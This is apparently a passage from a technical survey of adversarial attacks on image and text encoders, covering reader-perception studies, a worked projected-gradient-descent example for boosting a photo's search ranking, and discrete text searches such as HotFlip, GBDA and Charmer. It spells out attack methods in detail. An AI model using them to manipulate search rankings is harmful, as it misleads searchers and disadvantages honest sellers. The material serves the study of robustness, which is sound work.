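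Readers overlook some small errors. Someone reading for meaning may pass over a doubled "the" at the end of a line or read "jugde" as "judge". Swapping two letters inside a word generally disturbs reading less than swapping the first two, and a searcher skimming a page of results could easily miss such a swap. But readers can still see these errors if they look for them, and a spell checker will find a misspelling like "jugde" at once.

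Researchers who build text attacks usually rely on automatic stand-ins for human judgement, much as image researchers rely on norms. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, divide these into two kinds. Some rules limit which replacements an attack may try, for instance by allowing only synonyms. Others limit the distance between the old text and the new. Early attacks counted changed words or characters, and later ones often compare sentence embeddings. If h and h′ are the embeddings of the two texts, scaled to length 1, the attack may keep only edits for which

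1 − h · h′ ≤ ε

A limit on the estimated change in a text's meaning resembles a limit on pixel changes, but it can miss edits that people would notice, because an awkward sentence can mean almost the same thing as a fluent one. Raina and Gales, citing a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues, note that the usual limits often allow unnatural text.

The limits also vary between attacks. Raina and Gales trained a program to predict which texts are easy to attack with small changes. It worked on new texts and a new target model but failed on a different attack. They attribute this to inconsistent definitions of "small". Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit for images, where researchers agree on what the limit allows even if they disagree about whether people can see the changes.

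### What readers notice

For a long time there was little evidence about how readers respond to these texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that three had involved no human participants. The independent check by Morris and colleagues had ten participants and covered two attacks on one dataset. Dyrmishi and colleagues' own survey, mentioned earlier, was much more thorough. It had 378 participants and used more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. The altered texts came from nine word-replacement attacks on models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative.

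The survey had three parts. In the first, each person read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. In the second part, they looked for the changed words in four more altered texts, this time knowing how many there were. In the third, they compared those four texts with the originals and judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

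| Attack | Reader's label matches the original's (%) | Reader suspects a computer (%) | Altered words found, number known (%) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 1.70 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 39.4 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 2.09 |
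| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 2.47 |
| All attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8 | 21.4 | – | – |

Readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original's, but they also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for a difference of about 17 percentage points. Four of the nine attacks (FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler) had no significant effect on the labels people gave. The attacks damaged naturalness more. Readers suspected a computer was involved in 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals, and every attack raised suspicion well above the rate for the originals.

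BAE and CLARE both use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence. Readers suspected the resulting texts less often than those from most other attacks, but labelled them correctly barely more often than they would have by guessing. A word can fit the sentence and still turn a good review into a bad one. A seller would gain little from an edit that made their own product description wrong.

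Readers' suspicion was most strongly linked to how clear they found the text. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, close to the 21.4% for unaltered texts. So even these older attacks sometimes produced text that readers accepted almost as readily as unaltered text. Readers were also more suspicious of texts with more altered words, although they did not find a larger share of the altered words in them.

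The findings on grammar are harder to believe. According to the paper, readers suspected altered texts less often when they saw grammatical errors in them (44.6%) than when they saw none (73.0%). The paper also reports that people saw fewer errors in texts with more altered words, while an automatic grammar checker found more. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis mistakenly counted "yes" as the presence of errors, both findings would reverse and no longer be surprising. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and its claim that bad grammar does not arouse suspicion deserves little weight until someone checks how the answers were counted.

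The survey tested only word replacements in short English reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks on single characters because they considered them easy to notice and easy for a spelling checker to undo, so the survey didn't measure how often readers miss a well-placed misspelling. The attacks also predate today's fluent language models, whose text may look far less suspicious, as Dyrmishi acknowledges in *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*. An attacker who asks a current model to rephrase a whole passage would probably do better than any of the nine attacks in the table, though we can't tell from the survey by how much.

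### When the original is missing

A searcher sees only the altered item, which makes text edits harder to notice but matters less for faint pixel edits. A reader with both versions can find every replaced word, just as a computer can find every altered pixel. Without the original, a good synonym doesn't stand out, so replacing "now" with "currently" is imperceptible to a searcher even though a whole word has changed. Some image edits are also harder to notice without the original, since no one can tell that a photo used to be slightly darker or that a wall used to be a different colour. But many faint pixel edits would go unnoticed even in a side-by-side comparison.

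Searchers also have no particular reason to suspect that items have been altered. Nearly all the volunteers in these studies knew that some items were altered, and in several studies half of the items were. People choosing a kettle don't inspect the background of each photo for grain, and they see many clumsy product descriptions that no attacker has touched. Detection rates for both images and text are therefore likely to be lower in ordinary searches than in the experiments.

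A moderator is more like the volunteers but sees far fewer altered items. If 100 of every 100,000 uploaded texts were adversarial, a moderator as suspicious as Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers would flag about 60 of the altered texts and about 21,400 of the unaltered ones. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 flagged texts would be attacks. The moderator would have to become much less suspicious, and would then miss more of the attacks. Something similar may happen with images. When *SCOOTER* mixed its two subtlest kinds of altered picture with genuine ones, people were less confident that the genuine ones were real (an average rating of 0.59 or 0.72, compared with 0.92 or more in the other experiments) and took about four minutes longer.

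These experiments don't establish that images are a safer medium than text for an attacker, even though 60% of altered texts aroused suspicion and viewers caught 42% of altered pictures at 16/255. The text figure comes from attacks that predate fluent language models, and the image figure comes from a recent attack designed for a different kind of system. The two groups of volunteers also answered different questions. None of the experiments ran a fair test, which would show people search results containing both kinds of edit, without the originals or a warning.

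## Finding a harmful image edit with gradients

Most small edits to a picture hardly affect a model. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, and a model still labelled 51% of them correctly. When they computed edits for a particular model, it labelled none of the digits correctly, even though the edits were only about one sixteenth as strong as the noise. Small edits tried at random would therefore nearly always fail, but an attacker can use the gradient to compute a harmful one.

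### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a very simple model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds an edit η to the picture x, the score w · x becomes w · x + w · η. With a budget of ε, the best edit raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. The weights of a linear model are also its gradient, so this edit follows the gradient's signs. If the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by

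ε × m × n

Now suppose that the attacker chooses each sign by tossing a coin. If the weights are all the same size, each value still contributes ε × m, but most of the contributions cancel. The total is zero on average, and its typical size is only

ε × m × √n

The aligned edit is therefore √n times as strong as the random one. This factor is 28 for a 28 by 28 grey picture and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values. On the colour picture, with a budget of 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the aligned edit moves the score by 47 and the random edit by about 0.12, although both edits have the same norms.

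Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Such a change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

The damage would grow in proportion to the number of pixels, as the formula seems to imply, only if the weights stayed the same size. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that they don't. Engineers normally set a unit's starting weights roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is its number of inputs, to keep the signal at a steady strength from layer to layer. If m shrinks in this way, the effect of an aligned edit grows only as √n, while that of a random edit stays about the same. The factor of 388 between them doesn't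 change, because smaller weights weaken both edits equally.

### Projected gradient descent on a toy picture

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its sign. In a real network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so an attacker does better to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. To move a photo up the results for a query, the attacker does the following:

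1. Choose a target embedding t, such as the embedding of the query.
2. Run the current picture through the encoder and compute the cosine similarity between its embedding and t.
3. Compute how the similarity changes with each pixel value, and move every value by a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. Clip the result. Any value that is now outside the budget goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 goes back to 0 or 255.
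5. Repeat from the second step until the similarity stops rising.

To target many queries at once, Zhang and colleagues set t to the average of the queries' embeddings. If all the embeddings have length 1, the picture's average similarity to the queries equals the dot product of its embedding with t. The attack can therefore target a hundred queries by aiming at a single point, with no more computation per step than for one query.

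For example, suppose a picture has four brightness values, A to D, and the encoder outputs the differences (A − B, C − D). The budget is 8 and each step is 4. The picture's initial output is (16, −12), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. This is the embedding of the teapot photo in the earlier example, and the target is again the query "red bicycle", at (0.6, 0.8).

| Step | A | B | C | D | Encoder output | Similarity to the query |
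|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 | 2 | 100 | 112 | (16, −12) | 0.00 |
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 104 | 108 | (22, −4) | 0.45 |
| 2 | 26 | 0 | 108 | 104 | (26, 4) | 0.71 |
| 3 | 22 | 4 | 108 | 104 | (18, 4) | 0.76 |

The initial gradient is (0.03, −0.03, 0.04, −0.04), so the attacker raises A and C and lowers B and D. B would fall to −2, which is not a valid brightness, so it stops at 0. The gradient has the same signs in the next step, after which A, C and D have used their full budget.

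Then the gradient changes to about (−0.004, 0.004, 0.026, −0.026). The first number of the output is now too large compared with the second, so the attacker has to lower A and raise B. C and D would have to move further from their original values, but clipping prevents this.

Two more steps bring the similarity to 0.99, above the genuine bicycle photo's 0.96. A sixth step overshoots and reduces it to 0.80, so an attacker keeps the best version found or shortens the steps towards the end. The one-step attack, which moves every value by 8 at once, reaches only 0.71. Raising all four values by 8 doesn't change either difference, so the similarity stays the same.

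The toy encoder is unusually sensitive because its output consists of small differences between larger numbers. A real encoder can be much less sensitive to each pixel value and still be vulnerable, because the attacker can change so many values.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

PGD usually treats brightness as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker who computes 131.6 has to save 132. Pixel values are therefore discrete, as text is, and rounding them could in principle undo the attack.

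Under the linear argument, rounding barely weakens the edit. It moves each value by at most half a brightness step, and typically by about 0.29 of a step, in a direction largely unrelated to the gradient. The rounding errors therefore behave like a random edit and mostly cancel. Over n = 150,528 values, they change the score by about 0.29 × m × √n, compared with 8 × m × n for an aligned edit of 8 steps, so rounding loses roughly one part in 10,000 of the edit's effect.

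This fails for extremely faint edits. If every pixel value changes by less than half a brightness step, rounding restores the original picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely matters when pixel values can change by up to 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps), but that attackers can't ignore it when they make much smaller changes. Its remedy is to round and then adjust single pixel values until the attack works again. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) likewise found that rounding made almost no difference to larger edits. The attacks that became less effective were those that stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, because rounding could change it back.

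A seller whose photo only just outranks a competitor's has the same problem, and can solve it by running the attack longer to gain a margin. The seller could also use the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, as *DMS* (2024) proposes.

Rounding works because neighbouring brightness values, such as 131 and 132, look alike to people and get almost the same response from an encoder. But the tokens numbered 131 and 132 in a model's vocabulary may be unrelated words.

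### What an edit costs

Each step of PGD needs one gradient evaluation, which runs the encoder forwards and then backwards and typically takes about three times as long as embedding the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes one step, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used seven, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000. If an encoder takes 20 milliseconds to embed a picture, 1,000 steps take about a minute. An attacker who computes the edit on three models at once needs three evaluations per step.

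Finding a harmful edit takes much more work without the gradient. An attacker who can only submit images and read their embeddings could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but a single estimate would take 150,528 trial images. Some random search methods are more efficient. Zhang and colleagues allowed one of them 100,000 queries per image, and the altered image ranked first for at most 5% of searches on each of four models. With 1,000 gradient steps, it ranked first for between 62% and 98% of searches.

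Gradient attacks also seldom need a second attempt. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of several pictures. For any one picture, the resulting edits did very similar amounts of damage but differed from each other about as much as random edits would. This suggests that a picture has many unrelated harmful edits within the budget, and that an attacker can expect to find a good one from almost any starting point. However, the pictures were small (handwritten digits and photos 32 pixels wide), and the models assigned labels instead of ranking items.

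### Testing the linear explanation

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the reasoning about sums of weights still applies to them, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. As evidence, they cited their one-step attack, which assumes linearity and made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of altered digits.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each region. A straight line from a picture to its altered version crossed many regions, and lines in the direction of the one-step attack crossed more regions than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that the assumption is false.

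That conclusion seems too strong. A line can cross many regions while the slope, which is what matters to an attacker, changes little from one to the next. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks in several ways and found that the size of the gradient at the original picture predicted their vulnerability almost perfectly. Training against one-step attacks also protected the networks from PGD. However, the budget in that experiment was only 0.5% of the brightness range, a little over 1/255. Mądry and colleagues found that larger edits lined up less well with the original gradient. The linear argument therefore explains why tiny changes can add up, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 still has good reason to recompute the gradient as the picture changes.

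Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether larger pictures make networks more vulnerable. They took photos 32 pixels wide and enlarged them to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained a separate network for each size. The total size of the gradient grew with the square root of the number of values, as the theory predicts. The networks' vulnerability grew at the same rate, while their accuracy on unaltered photos stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the growth must have come from the networks, not the content of the photos.

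The edits in this test were about a fifth of a brightness step, so faint that they would be lost when the image was saved in an ordinary file. The test therefore measures sensitivity, not whether a usable attack would succeed. The accompanying proofs cover networks at the start of training, but not those with shortcut connections between layers, such as CLIP's image encoders.

More recent work supports the link with input size but disagrees about its cause. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared many image sizes and network designs and found that harmful edits became easier to construct as the number of input values increased. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026)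 attributes vulnerability to the number of independent directions in which a picture can change without changing what the model recognizes in it, rather than to the pixel count. Engineers can reduce this number by training the model differently.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposes that an attack's success depends on how many input values the attacker controls compared with the size of the output they want to dictate. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has a very small output, so the attacker has a large advantage. An embedding is harder to control because the attacker has to influence many numbers at once. Even so, a 224 by 224 picture has 49 pixel values for each number in a 3,072-number embedding, and a seller only has to bring their photo's embedding closer to the query than those of competing photos.

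### Patterns that people do not see

The linear argument doesn't explain why a trained model gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns are useful because training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the right answer, whether or not people can see it. If a barely visible texture is more common in photos of cats than in photos of dogs, the model will learn to rely on it, and an attacker can then add that texture to a photo of a dog.

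To test this, they slightly altered each picture in a training set so that an existing network would give it a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see only a dog. They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary ones. If the edits were meaningless noise, the new networks should have learned almost nothing.

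| Training pictures | Correct on small photos (CIFAR-10) | Correct on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call real dogs cats. The networks still did much better than the 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns.

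In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns used by a network that resisted attack. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a much more resistant network, so the vulnerability depends partly on what the training pictures contain.

This account, which explains why the model gives weight to faint patterns, is compatible with the linear argument, which explains why many faint changes can outweigh the visible content. It doesn't explain every harmful edit, though. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed some that contain no useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause. A network often has to represent more features than it has separate directions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can shift one by slightly changing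 many unrelated ones. The paper's experiments on toy models and one small image network support this as a contributing cause but don't rule out the others.

The explanations lead to different expectations about transfer. If models learn the same useful patterns from similar photos, an edit that exploits those patterns should work on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this, because edits transferred most often to the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures. But in Zhang and colleagues' test on search models, edits transferred well only between two closely related encoders. Making an image rank first for thousands of queries is harder than causing a wrong label, which may explain part of the difference.

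### What holds for current image encoders

Much of this evidence comes from small networks that label small pictures, so the exact error rates are a poor guide for search operators today. The method, however, has carried over with little change. Encoders of the CLIP type rank by cosine similarity, which has a gradient with respect to every pixel, and Zhang and colleagues showed that PGD works on several public ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) still treats PGD as a standard attack on CLIP, stronger than the one-step method. Besides recompressing uploads, operators can fine-tune the encoder on altered pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that this makes the encoder much more resistant but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

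Finding an edit with so little computation requires white-box access. Anyone can download the CLIP and ImageBind models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, but Amazon and Google offer their newer embedding models as services, so outside attackers must use slower or less reliable black-box methods.

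## Finding a harmful text edit by discrete search

A text encoder first looks up a fixed vector, called a token embedding, for each token. It then computes with ordinary numbers, much as an image encoder does, so an attacker can calculate how a slight change to any of those vectors would affect the score. But a search system accepts only text, and a vector slightly different from the one for "used" doesn't correspond to any word.

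### Why small steps don't work

The advertisement in the earlier example, "used bike for sale", had the embedding (0.96, 0.28) and a similarity of 0.80 to the query "red bicycle". Suppose the encoder adds the token embeddings and scales the total to length 1. The words "bike for sale" contribute (3.8, 0.4) and "used" contributes (1, 1), for a total of (4.8, 1.4). The seller wants to replace "used" with a word that brings the advertisement closer to the query.

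The gradient at "used" is about (−0.034, 0.115). Moving the word's embedding one unit in that direction, to (0.72, 1.96), would raise the similarity to 0.90, but no word has that embedding. The nearest word is still "used", so rounding to the nearest word restores the original advertisement, just as rounding undoes a pixel change of less than half a brightness step. Replacing "used" with the next nearest word, "old" at (2, 1), lowers the similarity to 0.77.

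A longer step would reach other words, but the gradient becomes less reliable with distance. The attacker may also have only 20 tokens to change in a product description, so each replacement has to contribute far more than a change to a single pixel value does.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared six ways of attacking text classifiers. One closely copied the one-step image attack. It replaced a word with the one whose embedding differed from the original's in the directions that best matched the signs of the gradient. This was the only method whose success the paper rated as low. However, it also chose at random which words to replace, which probably accounts for some of its failures.

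### Scoring every swap from one gradient

The gradient is still useful for comparing whole replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, proposed a rule for this. If the current token has the embedding a, a possible replacement has the embedding b, and g is the gradient at that position, then

estimated gain = g · (b − a)

HotFlip states the rule using one-hot vectors, which have an entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0s elsewhere. The two forms are equivalent for a model that looks up token embeddings.

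The rule needs one forward and one backward run of the model, regardless of the number of possible replacements. A 20-token description and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow almost 600,000 single-token swaps, and an attacker without the rule would have to run the model on each one.

However, the estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one word to the next. In the bicycle example, this leads to the wrong choice:

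| Replacement for "used" | Token embedding | Estimated gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "old" | (2, 1) | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| "vintage" | (0, 4) | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| "cheap" | (−5, 5) | +0.66 | −0.15 |

The rule selects "cheap", which makes the advertisement less similar to the query. It predicts a similarity of 1.46, although cosine similarity can't exceed 1. The embedding of "cheap" is so far from that of "used" that the swap moves the total embedding past the query and too far to the other side. For "old", whose embedding is close to that of "used", the estimate is almost exact.

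The seller can avoid this mistake by using the rule only to draw up a shortlist and then running the model on each candidate. Two runs are enough here to show that "vintage" is better than "cheap". In real models, the shortlist may have to be longer. Lei, Wu and colleagues point out in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) that even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, and that many networks contain units whose response changes abruptly.

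Instead of checking its candidates in this way, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap and follows several sequences of swaps at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four subjects. They let HotFlip change up to 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the articles, it made the classifier choose a wrong subject with at least 90% confidence. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. The classifier had been only 57% confident about that story, which made its label easier to change.

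The same method did much worse on whole words. To preserve the meaning of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they could change the classifier's answer on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Scoring the swaps took as little computation as before, but hardly any acceptable swap affected the classifier enough to change its answer.

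Character edits give an attacker more options because a reader can usually still recognize the altered word, while the model may process it as a different one. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the classifier's internal representation included "moral" and "coral".

### Replacing one word at a time

An attacker who can see the model's scores but not its gradient can find word replacements by trial and error. In each round, a full greedy search tries every allowed replacement for every word and keeps the single change that raises the score most.

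Yang and colleagues' version saves most of these runs by ranking the words first. It blanks out each word to measure how much the model depends on it, then tries replacements only for the most important ones. If a text has d words and the attacker may change k of them, with m candidates for each, the search takes about d + k × m runs. To preserve the meaning, they restricted the candidates to words whose embeddings are close to the original word's. This is a rough filter, since opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings.

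They also trained a separate network to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. Once trained, it produces an edit without running the target model. It was less successful than greedy search, but it could suit a seller with thousands of descriptions to alter.

Lei and colleagues used the size of the gradient at each word to pick five words, then ran the model on every combination of allowed replacements for those five. They compared this method with full greedy search and with a method that relies on gradient estimates alone. All three methods drew on the same candidates and could replace up to 20% of the words. The figures are the percentage of texts on which the attack succeeded.

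| Texts | Gradient estimates only | Full greedy search | Gradient picks words, trial runs pick replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Emails | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Business reviews | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

The combined method took about a quarter as long as full greedy search. It also succeeded more often, which is more surprising because greedy search tests every single-word replacement. Lei and colleagues suggest this is partly because their classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units on every run, which made its scores noisy. This noise could hide the effect of one new word, but the effect of five was easier to detect. The advantage might therefore be smaller against an ordinary search encoder, which gives the same text the same embedding every time.

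Trying combinations soon takes a lot of computation. If each of the five words has three possible replacements, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions to test, counting those that leave some words unchanged. With 15 replacements for each word, there are more than a million. Lei and colleagues allowed at most 15 replacements per word and discarded any that differed too much in meaning or that changed a language model's estimate of the sentence's probability by more than a set limit. These filters keep the text readable and shorten the search.

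Rephrasing whole sentences before replacing individual words made the attack succeed more often. On business reviews, replacing up to 10% of the words changed the classifier's answer about 5% of the time. Rephrasing up to 60% of the sentences first raised this to almost 60%. A rephrased sentence can differ from the original in many tokens at once and still mean the same thing, which separate word swaps rarely achieve.

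### Following several versions at once

Greedy search can miss replacements that only work together. Suppose a snack bar wants its menu to rank higher for "hot dog". Adding "hot" alone might bring the menu closer to queries about soup, and adding "dog" alone might bring it closer to queries about pets. Neither word helps much by itself, so greedy search may reject both.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly altered texts instead of one. In each round, it tries further changes to all of them and keeps the best few. With a beam width of 8, it can keep the menu with "hot" even if seven other versions score higher. A beam width of 1 gives greedy search. Wider beams optimize the same score and can use the same filters for meaning and grammar, but the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the beam width.

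Evolutionary search starts with a population of differently altered texts and uses the model's score to choose which to combine. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to combine a pair of parent texts. One takes each word at random from either parent, and the other joins a fragment from each. If every replacement comes from a list of near-synonyms, every changed word in the combined text will also be a near-synonym. But two words that are each acceptable may not fit together grammatically, so the attacker still has to check the whole sentence.

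Consider a 50-word description in which an attacker may replace five words, each with 15 possible replacements. The costs are approximately as follows, with the population and number of generations chosen only as an example:

| Search | Cost |
|---|---|
| Every combination | 1.6 trillion runs |
| Beam search, width 8 | 23,600 runs |
| Full greedy search | 3,600 runs |
| Evolutionary search, 60 texts for 20 generations | 1,200 runs |
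| Greedy search with the words ranked first | 125 runs |
| Greedy search with HotFlip's estimates | 5 gradient evaluations |

The best search method can depend on how many queries the attacker can make. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared methods under the same query limits. On film and business reviews, ranking the words first worked best when the limit was low, but full greedy search and beam search did better when it was higher. Evolutionary search did worse. On a dataset of sentence pairs, ranking the words didn't help enough to justify the queries it used. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries would therefore choose a different method from one who can run a copy of the model on their own computer.

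### How close greedy search gets to the best edit

All these methods leave most combinations untested, so none can guarantee the best edit. Lei and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can find the best edit in every case unless a large family of problems that mathematicians believe to be intractable can also be solved efficiently.

Their proof uses a puzzle called subset sum. Suppose an encoder turns a text into a single number by adding up a number for each word. An attacker wants to raise the total by exactly 28 and can choose from four replacements, which would add 5, 9, 14 and 20. Greedy search takes 20 first because it comes closest to 28. It then adds 9, which makes 29, and stops because another replacement would move the total further from 28. The right answer is 5 + 9 + 14. Checking all 16 combinations is easy here, but 50 possible replacements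 allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such puzzle.

If the attacker could make part of a replacement, the puzzle would be trivial, because they could take all of the 20 and eight ninths of the 9. Pixel values allow something close to this, because an attacker can change each one by a little or a lot. But the proof is weaker evidence of a contrast between images and text than it seems, because finding the best pixel edit for a deep network is also intractable in general. PGD succeeds because an attacker only needs an edit that is good enough, and this is also all that an attacker needs for text.

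Lei and colleagues also worked out when greedy search is certain to be good enough. Let f(S) be the highest score that an attacker can reach by replacing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if replacing one more word helps less when the attacker has already replaced others. For any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any word w outside Y,

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y)

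When this holds, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain for the same number of replaced words. If the best five-word edit would raise the score by 0.50, greedy search will raise it by at least 0.31, which might still leave a seller behind a competing item that scores 0.40 higher.

They proved that two kinds of network satisfy the condition, but only in very simplified forms. The first processes non-overlapping groups of words and combines the results without negative weights. For this network, the proof also requires that no replacement lower the response of any pattern detector. The second processes the text in order but carries only one number forward from each word to the next. Modern search encoders have neither structure. They also compute each word's contribution from the words around it, so two replacements can help more together than separately,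 as in the hot dog example.

Ordinary greedy search doesn't quite match the theorem either, because it keeps its earlier replacements fixed, whereas computing f(S) means finding the best combination of replacements for all the words in S. The theorem therefore suggests why greedy search might work well, but only experiments can show whether it does on a real encoder.

### Searching over mixtures of words

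Another approach uses gradients to adjust mixtures of words, then converts the result to real text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, GBDA. For each position in the text, GBDA stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives a blend of token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. In the bicycle example, a blend of 70% "vintage" and 30% "used" has the embedding (0.3, 3.1), and moving to 75% and 25% changes it only slightly. The attacker can therefore take small gradient steps, as with an image.

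A good blend may correspond to no good word, so GBDA adds random noise that pushes each position towards a single token during the search. It minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = failure to fool the model + λ₁ × improbability of the text + λ₂ × change in meaning

A language model supplies the second term, and the third compares a language model's embeddings of the words in the old and new texts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily grammar and meaning count in the search. Greedy search can use similar measures to reject candidates, but here they contribute to the gradient and steer the whole search. Each step runs both the language model and the target forwards and backwards. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000, the search adjusts 600,000 numbers, four times the number of values in a small photo.

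The attacker then draws real texts from the probabilities and tests them until one works. Guo and colleagues reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 3.5% on news articles. They concluded that gradient search can close the gap between attacks on text and attacks on images.

They also drew texts from probabilities computed on a different model, GPT-2, and tried them on BERT. This lowered BERT's accuracy on the news articles to 8.8% with 107 queries, compared with 12.6% and 357 queries for TextFooler, one of the word-replacement attacks in the reader survey described earlier. The 107 queries don't include the work done on GPT-2, so GBDA needs fewer queries to BERT but not necessarily less computing.

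Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, later ran GBDA with its default settings against BERT on the same news dataset and succeeded on only 42% of the articles, whereas Guo and colleagues' figures imply about 96%. The number of texts drawn for each article, or some other setting, may explain the difference. The rerun succeeded 98% of the time on another task, so the method can work, but its success seems to depend heavily on the task and settings.

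### Searching one character at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained better results with a simpler method, Charmer, which uses greedy search and no gradients. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Charmer first tries a space at every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, to find the 20 positions where a change matters most. It then tries every character at those positions and keeps the best version. If the model still gives the right answer, Charmer repeats these steps on that version.

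A description of 100 characters has 201 such positions. With an alphabet of 70 characters, plus deletion, there are 201 × 71 = 14,271 possible edits and more than 10¹⁶ sequences of four edits. Charmer runs the model 201 times to rank the positions, then 20 × 71 = 1,420 times to choose an edit at one of the top 20, so four edits take about 6,500 runs. One step of PGD on an image takes about as much compute as three runs and can change every pixel value.

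Even so, the search is quick on small models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured these averages for BERT on a single powerful graphics processor:

| Task | Success (%) | Characters changed | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
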